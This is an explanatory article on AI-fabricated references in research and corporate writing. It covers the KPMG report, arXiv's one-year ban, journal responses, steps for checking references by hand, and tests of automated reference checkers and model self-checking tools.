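GPT-4o fabricated 19.9% of its references in the Deakin test. At that rate, authors would produce arXiv's 0.39% fabrication rate if they took 2% of their references from the model and checked none of them, or if they took 10% and caught four-fifths of the fabricated ones. Both would give the same audit result, so the low published rate doesn't show that authors check carefully.

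Both audits look for papers that do not exist, so the right comparison is with the 19.9%, not with the any-fault rate of 56%.

### The KPMG report

Company reports do not go through peer review, and their readers may have no reason to look up the sources. In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, about how businesses use AI to serve customers. GPTZero published an investigation of the report on 12 June 2026.

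Going Concern's *KPMG redefines excellence in the age of AI by using AI* quotes GPTZero's count of the report's 45 references:

| GPTZero's finding | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 11% |
| Real source, but with a paraphrased title or false details | 28 | 62% |
| Too vague or flawed to settle | 12 | 27% |

By this count, up to 40 of the 45 references (89%) had some fault, but at most 12 (27%), and possibly none, were fabricated. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports that 40 of the 45 titles are "fake". This is the same mistake as in the Tech.co headline, because most of those references lead to a real source.

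The false statements in the report's text were more serious, and a perfect reference list would not have prevented them. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London said that KPMG's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading.

KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation, but the withdrawal is not an admission that a chatbot wrote the text. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* suggests careless use of AI search. That would fit the many real sources with garbled details, but it is a guess based on the pattern of errors.

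GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases because they advertise the need for its products. However, The Decoder reports that the *Financial Times* verified the errors, and the four organisations could check whether the claims about them were true. GPTZero's attribution of the errors to AI has less independent support.

### arXiv's one-year ban

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to 404 Media, it applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". Examples include invented references and chatbot comments left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary.

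The penalty is a one-year ban. Dietterich said that after the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept an author's work before arXiv will post it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). In that version, authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and the peer-review condition applies "in a number of cases" and typically ends after three submissions.

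arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program and through readers' complaints. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, unless somebody added them without their consent. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration. CERN Courier describes the ban as stricter enforcement of existing rules, which already made authors responsible for everything in their papers.

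Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban widely. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, and Zhao's estimates imply thousands of affected papers a year. The high standard of proof protects people who made an ordinary mistake, but it also adds to the staff's work. Richardson told Times Higher Education that authors will have little reason to check their references if arXiv punishes only a few of them.

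### What journals do

When the *Lancet* team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends new submissions back to their authors if any references look suspect. It usually rejects a paper if such references make up more than a small proportion of the list or seriously undermine the manuscript. PLOS, a non-profit publisher, was still exploring automated screening. It does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent.

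The British Educational Research Association uses a Wiley system that screens submissions for reference errors and alerts the editors, who may reject the paper or ask for corrections. In May 2026 the association removed 19 published papers, as Grove (2026) reports in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*

Editors disagree about when to retract. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* audit that a journal should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for the whole text. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health thinks it depends on what the reference supports. Topaz agrees, and considers a correction more proportionate when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings. Many of the 2,810 papers in the audit would qualify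 for a correction by that standard, though editors would have to read each one to check what the fabricated references support.

### Objections to punishing authors

Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, told Grove that including an invented reference in a paper is like driving three miles an hour over the speed limit. Because papers pass between co-authors, he thinks it unreasonable to risk a ban for everyone who failed to check every reference. He considers it much worse to cite a real paper for a claim it does not contain, and argues that invented references are too obviously wrong to damage the literature.

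Miller is probably right about which fault is worse. But the evidence contradicts the idea that invented references are obvious. Reviewers and editors let through most of those in the preprints that Zhao and colleagues followed. Zhao's team also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for papers that don't exist, and later authors might mistake these papers for real ones.

David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, would retract papers with invented references even when the mistake was unintentional. If authors do not check something as easy as a reference, Sanders asks, why should readers trust them to have checked their data? This is a good reason to examine such papers more closely but a weaker reason to retract them automatically, because neither audit tested whether they also have worse data.

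Penalties may also fall mainly on beginners. Researchers whose papers contain invented references tend to have published less, and a year without arXiv could harm a doctoral student more than a professor. Sholto David, who investigates research misconduct, worries about catching students unfairly, but told Grove that arXiv's policy "seems reasonable at first glance". He objects more strongly to marking universities down for retractions, because they might then avoid retracting their own bad research.

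Miller expects invented references to disappear within a few years, or even months, which would make long-term penalties unnecessary. The audits show no sign of a decline, but papers published in early 2026 mostly reflect the tools authors used in 2025.

In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis (2026) suggests that journals and conferences stop treating long reference lists as evidence of scholarship and require fewer references, each relevant to a claim in the paper. Authors would then have less reason to ask a chatbot for extra references, and reviewers would have fewer to check.

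## How to check a reference

You can usually check whether a paper exists in a few minutes with a free search engine. The procedure below builds on the searches Linardon's team used to trace GPT-4o's references. It adds a check of the identifier at the start, because this is the quickest check, and a check of the cited passage at the end.

1. Open the DOI or PMID and compare the title and authors on the page with those in the reference. This catches identifiers that lead nowhere or to another paper. If the title and authors match, the paper exists, and the same page usually shows whether the year, volume or page numbers are wrong.
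2. If the identifier is missing or wrong, search for the exact title in quotation marks. This finds real papers with a bad identifier.
3. If the title search fails, search for the authors' names together. This finds real papers whose titles the chatbot has garbled.
4. If that fails too, look through the journal issue or conference proceedings where the paper should have appeared. If it is missing there too, treat the reference as fabricated.
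5. If the paper exists, read the passage that should support the claim. Only this step catches an unsupported claim. Illingworth and Jack's poetry paper would pass all the others, even as the source for the false 27% figure about memory.

A working DOI doesn't prove that a reference is real, because it may lead to an unrelated paper, as many of the DOIs in GPT-4o's fabricated references did. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assembled 2,526 real and false references. On the main part of the collection, a program that just checked whether DOIs worked caught only 21.8% of the false ones.

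*GhostCite*, which also audited papers from eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security, shows why the later steps matter. A title search for "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" found nothing. A longer search found a paper by the same authors at the same conference, titled "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning" and followed by a long subtitle, so the reference was inaccurate rather than fabricated.

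A supposed 2018 paper on detecting tampered computer chips had an entry in Google Scholar, but only because other papers cited it. The volume and page numbers did not match the journal's records, and the paper was not in the journal's archive. A Google Scholar entry alone therefore does not show that a paper exists.

### What researchers say they do

*GhostCite* also includes a survey of how researchers handle references. The team advertised it on social media and emailed 300 authors and committee members from the eight conferences. They received 97 replies and dropped three as contradictory, which left 94, mostly from computer scientists.

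Of the 75 respondents who used AI tools, 65 (87%) said they always verify a reference from such a tool, even if it looks perfect. Yet 39 of all 94 respondents (41.5%) admitted they had copied a BibTeX entry (a block of reference details in a standard format) from the internet without checking it.

The two answers are more compatible than they seem. One question was about references from AI tools, and the other was about whether people had *ever* copied an entry from anywhere online. Only 13 people said they did so often, while 26 said rarely. Someone could check everything a chatbot produces and still have once pasted an unchecked entry from Google Scholar.

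People may also exaggerate how careful they are. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that self-reports do not measure how often people insert invalid references. *GhostCite* nevertheless claims that participants who used AI inserted them more often, which its questionnaire could not show.

Copying reference details from a website is risky because even reputable sites get them wrong. The publisher's page is a safer source than a "cite" button. Sixteen papers in the audit gave the same false title for a paper on a method called AugMix, and the team found it in the output of the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that many conferences use for peer review. Yet 61 of the 84 people who said where they get reference details named Google Scholar's "Cite" button.

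Peer review adds little protection. Of the 30 reviewers in the survey, seven said they check references carefully, 18 said they skim them, and five said they don't look at them at all. Thorough checking is also slow. Sixteen research assistants took about a month to check the 2,530 references that *GhostCite*'s software had flagged, with each reference checked at least twice.

### How a matching score works

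Software replaces the reader's judgement with a rule about how closely a reference must match a database record. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser gives each reference a score from 0 to 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Each of the three measures runs from 0 to 1. Title similarity is the number of distinct words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in both titles combined. A score of 80 or more confirms the reference, 65 to 79 makes it a "probable" match, and anything lower counts as no match.

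The table illustrates the formula with four altered references to Illingworth and Jack's 2018 paper, "Rhyme and reason: using poetry to talk to underserved audiences about environmental change".

| Reference | Title | Authors | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real paper, dated 2019 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| The real title and year, with invented authors | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| An invented paper by the same authors in 2018, "Rhyme and reason: using poetry to talk to schoolchildren about ocean plastic pollution" | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
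| The real paper with a garbled title, "Rhyme and reason: using poetry to reach underserved communities on climate change" | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 |

The invented title and the real one each have 12 distinct words and share eight of them. Together they contain 16 distinct words, so their similarity is 8 ÷ 16, or 0.5, which earns 30 of the 60 points for the title.

The reference with the wrong year passes, which is the right result for a test of whether the paper exists. But a user who took "confirmed" to mean "correct" would keep the wrong year. The reference with invented authors also passes. The score doesn't cover the journal, volume, pages or DOI, so a confirmed reference may have errors in any of them.

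The invented paper and the garbled real one both score 70, so no threshold can separate them. At 80, the software rejects both. At 65, it accepts both. Naser's web check of a sample gives a rough idea of what that change would do to the full set of 69,557 references:

| Threshold | References rejected | Real references among them | Fabricated references accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 29,028 | about 17,300 | few or none |
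| 65 | 12,089 | about 1,300 | about 900 |

With a lower threshold, the check accepts about 16,000 more real references and about 900 more fabricated ones. That is worthwhile for estimating a fabrication rate, but an editor who wanted to catch every fabrication might still prefer a threshold of 80 and check the rejected references by hand.

### Tests of reference checkers in 2026

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found 71 real and 33 problematic. The 33 included some with wrong titles or DOIs and some that nobody could trace.

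| Checker | Problematic references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

HalRef flagged real and problematic references at almost the same rate, so its warnings didn't help tell them apart in this test. Its developer built it for papers in the format of one group of conferences, which may explain the poor result. The test was also small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from a single document.

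Many false alarms arise because the software has to extract each reference from a PDF before searching for it, and often garbles the text. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) found that Hallucinator wrongly flagged 3% of real references when given clean BibTeX entries, but 17% of those it managed to extract from PDFs. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) reports a similar problem. The program issued 1,334 warnings about the existence of references in 27 papers, or about 49 per paper, mostly for references without DOIs that it had looked up with a simple title search.

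Li and colleagues made most of their 1,156 faulty BibTeX entries by changing one detail of a reference to a real paper, so their test mainly covers inaccurate references. GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the faulty entries and wrongly flagged 6% of the correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 87% and wrongly flagged 2%. Hallucinator, which relies on titles and authors and can miss a wrong year or DOI, caught only 24%.

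The team's own system, CiteTracer, caught nearly all the faulty entries and wrongly flagged 3% of the real ones. It also identified 929 of 957 references (97%) that the organisers of two conferences had judged to be fabricated, and marked the other 28 as uncertain. The conference references were easier to catch because they averaged more than two kinds of error each. None of them were real, so this test doesn't measure false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) has the same limitation. Its test consists of 100 known fabrications, so a program that flagged every reference would get a perfect score.

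Kim and colleagues compared language models with and without access to databases. These are some of their results:

| Checker | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 91% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% |
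| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% |

Database lookups helped GPT-5.1 catch more false references but did not reduce its false alarms. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or if its details conflict with a record.

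The method in the last row of the table comes close to that approach. A rule-based program, bibtex-updater, settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to the language model, which can look them up. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit.

Models checking from memory are also more likely to flag a real paper as fake if it is too new to be in their training data. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. A researcher who asked it to check a list of recent papers would have to verify most of the real ones by hand.

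The rates in all these tests depend on how the researchers made the false references. Rao and colleagues report that the system in *CiteAudit* (2026) was 97% accurate on artificial examples but 90% on real cases. The ranking can also depend on what counts as a false accusation. In the test by Kim and colleagues, bibtex-updater does better alone than with a language model if flagging a real paper with wrong details counts as one.

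### Why most warnings can be false

If fabricated references are rare, most of a checker's warnings can be wrong even if it seldom flags a real reference. In the *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers, about 1 in 24,000 of the references checked was fabricated. Suppose a checker catches every fabrication and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 real references, which is far better than any checker in the tests above. For each fabricated reference it catches, it also flags about 24 of the 23,999 real ones, so only about one warning in 25 is correct.

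The general formula is:

false alarms per fabricated reference = false-alarm rate × (1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is the share of references that are fabricated. The table compares that checker with one that wrongly flags 1 in 20 real references, a rate closer to the better test results.

| Where the references come from | Share fabricated | False alarms per fabrication, at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
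| The *Lancet* audit | 1 in 24,000 | 24 | 1,200 |
| arXiv, August 2025 | 1 in 260 | 0.26 | 13 |
| GPT-4o's reviews in the Deakin test | 1 in 5 | 0.004 | 0.2 |

A checker that raises too many false alarms for a publisher can still be useful to someone checking a chatbot's list. Of GPT-4o's 176 references, 141 were real. A checker that wrongly flags 1 in 20 real references would flag about seven of those, and a person could sort them out in an afternoon.

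*GhostCite* audited about 2.2 million references in published papers, and its software flagged only 2,530. Of these, 603 were untraceable and 136 had wrong details. The other 1,791 were real papers or non-academic sources such as websites, so there were about three false alarms for every untraceable reference.

Kim and colleagues report that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, found a significant false-alarm rate when it screened its 2026 submissions automatically. A warning amounts to an accusation against a named author, so an editor should follow the manual steps before acting on it.

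### Asking several models

Naser suggests two filters that need no database. One is to check whether several models independently give the same reference. Such a reference is more likely to be real, because models tend to give the same well-known papers but different made-up ones. Naser's software confirmed 16.5% of the titles given by only one model, 87.4% of those given by two, and 95.6% of those given by at least three.

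The other filter is to ask one model the same question three times. The software confirmed 88.9% of the titles that appeared in at least two answers, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared in only one.

Both filters discard real papers. At least 16.5% of the titles from a single model were real, and the true share was probably higher, because the software rejects many real papers at a threshold of 80. Naser does not report how many real papers the filters discard. Most of them are probably obscure papers, which a specialist may need most.

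These figures may also overstate how well the filters work. If they include the prompts that listed real papers to choose from, some of the agreement comes from models copying the same list. Related models also agree more than unrelated ones, so asking two versions of GPT-5 is a weaker check than asking models from different companies.

### Letting the model check its own web addresses

Rao and colleagues wrote a small program, urlhealth, that a model can use to check web addresses before it finishes an answer. The program labels each address as live, dead but archived, probably invented, or unknown. The model can then replace the bad addresses and check again.

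Three models used urlhealth on 435 questions from experts in many fields:

| Model | Addresses that did not work, before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6-fold |

The final rates are probably a little too low. Between 10% and 20% of addresses remained in the unknown group, often because a website blocked the program. When the team opened a sample of these in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each model's rate. The paper also classifies 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably invented. This is hard to reconcile with a final rate of 0.6% unless the 1.8% includes addresses that the model later withdrew.

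A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, benefited much less. It ran the checks but kept producing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented addresses remained, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers did not work.

A working link passes only part of the manual procedure, because the page may be about something else. A model that has to replace a dead link could choose any working page on roughly the right subject. Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

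### The proposal to use plagiarism software

Linardon's team suggests that journals look for fabricated references with plagiarism software, which compares a manuscript with published text. The team would treat a match as a sign that the source is real, and an editor would look more closely at any reference without a match.

This method would miss fabricated references that have already spread, because a match shows only that somebody has printed the same words before. The supposed paper on tampered chips would match because other papers cite it, and so would the false AugMix title, which appeared in 16 papers. The method is still appealing because many journals already have the software, and a newly invented reference should not match anything.

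It would also raise false alarms. A real paper might have no match if nobody has cited it and the software's collection does not include it, which is most likely for new or obscure papers. The Deakin team did not test the proposal, so neither error rate is known. Looking up the title and authors in a bibliographic database is a better first check, because it searches for the paper itself and lets the editor read the record.
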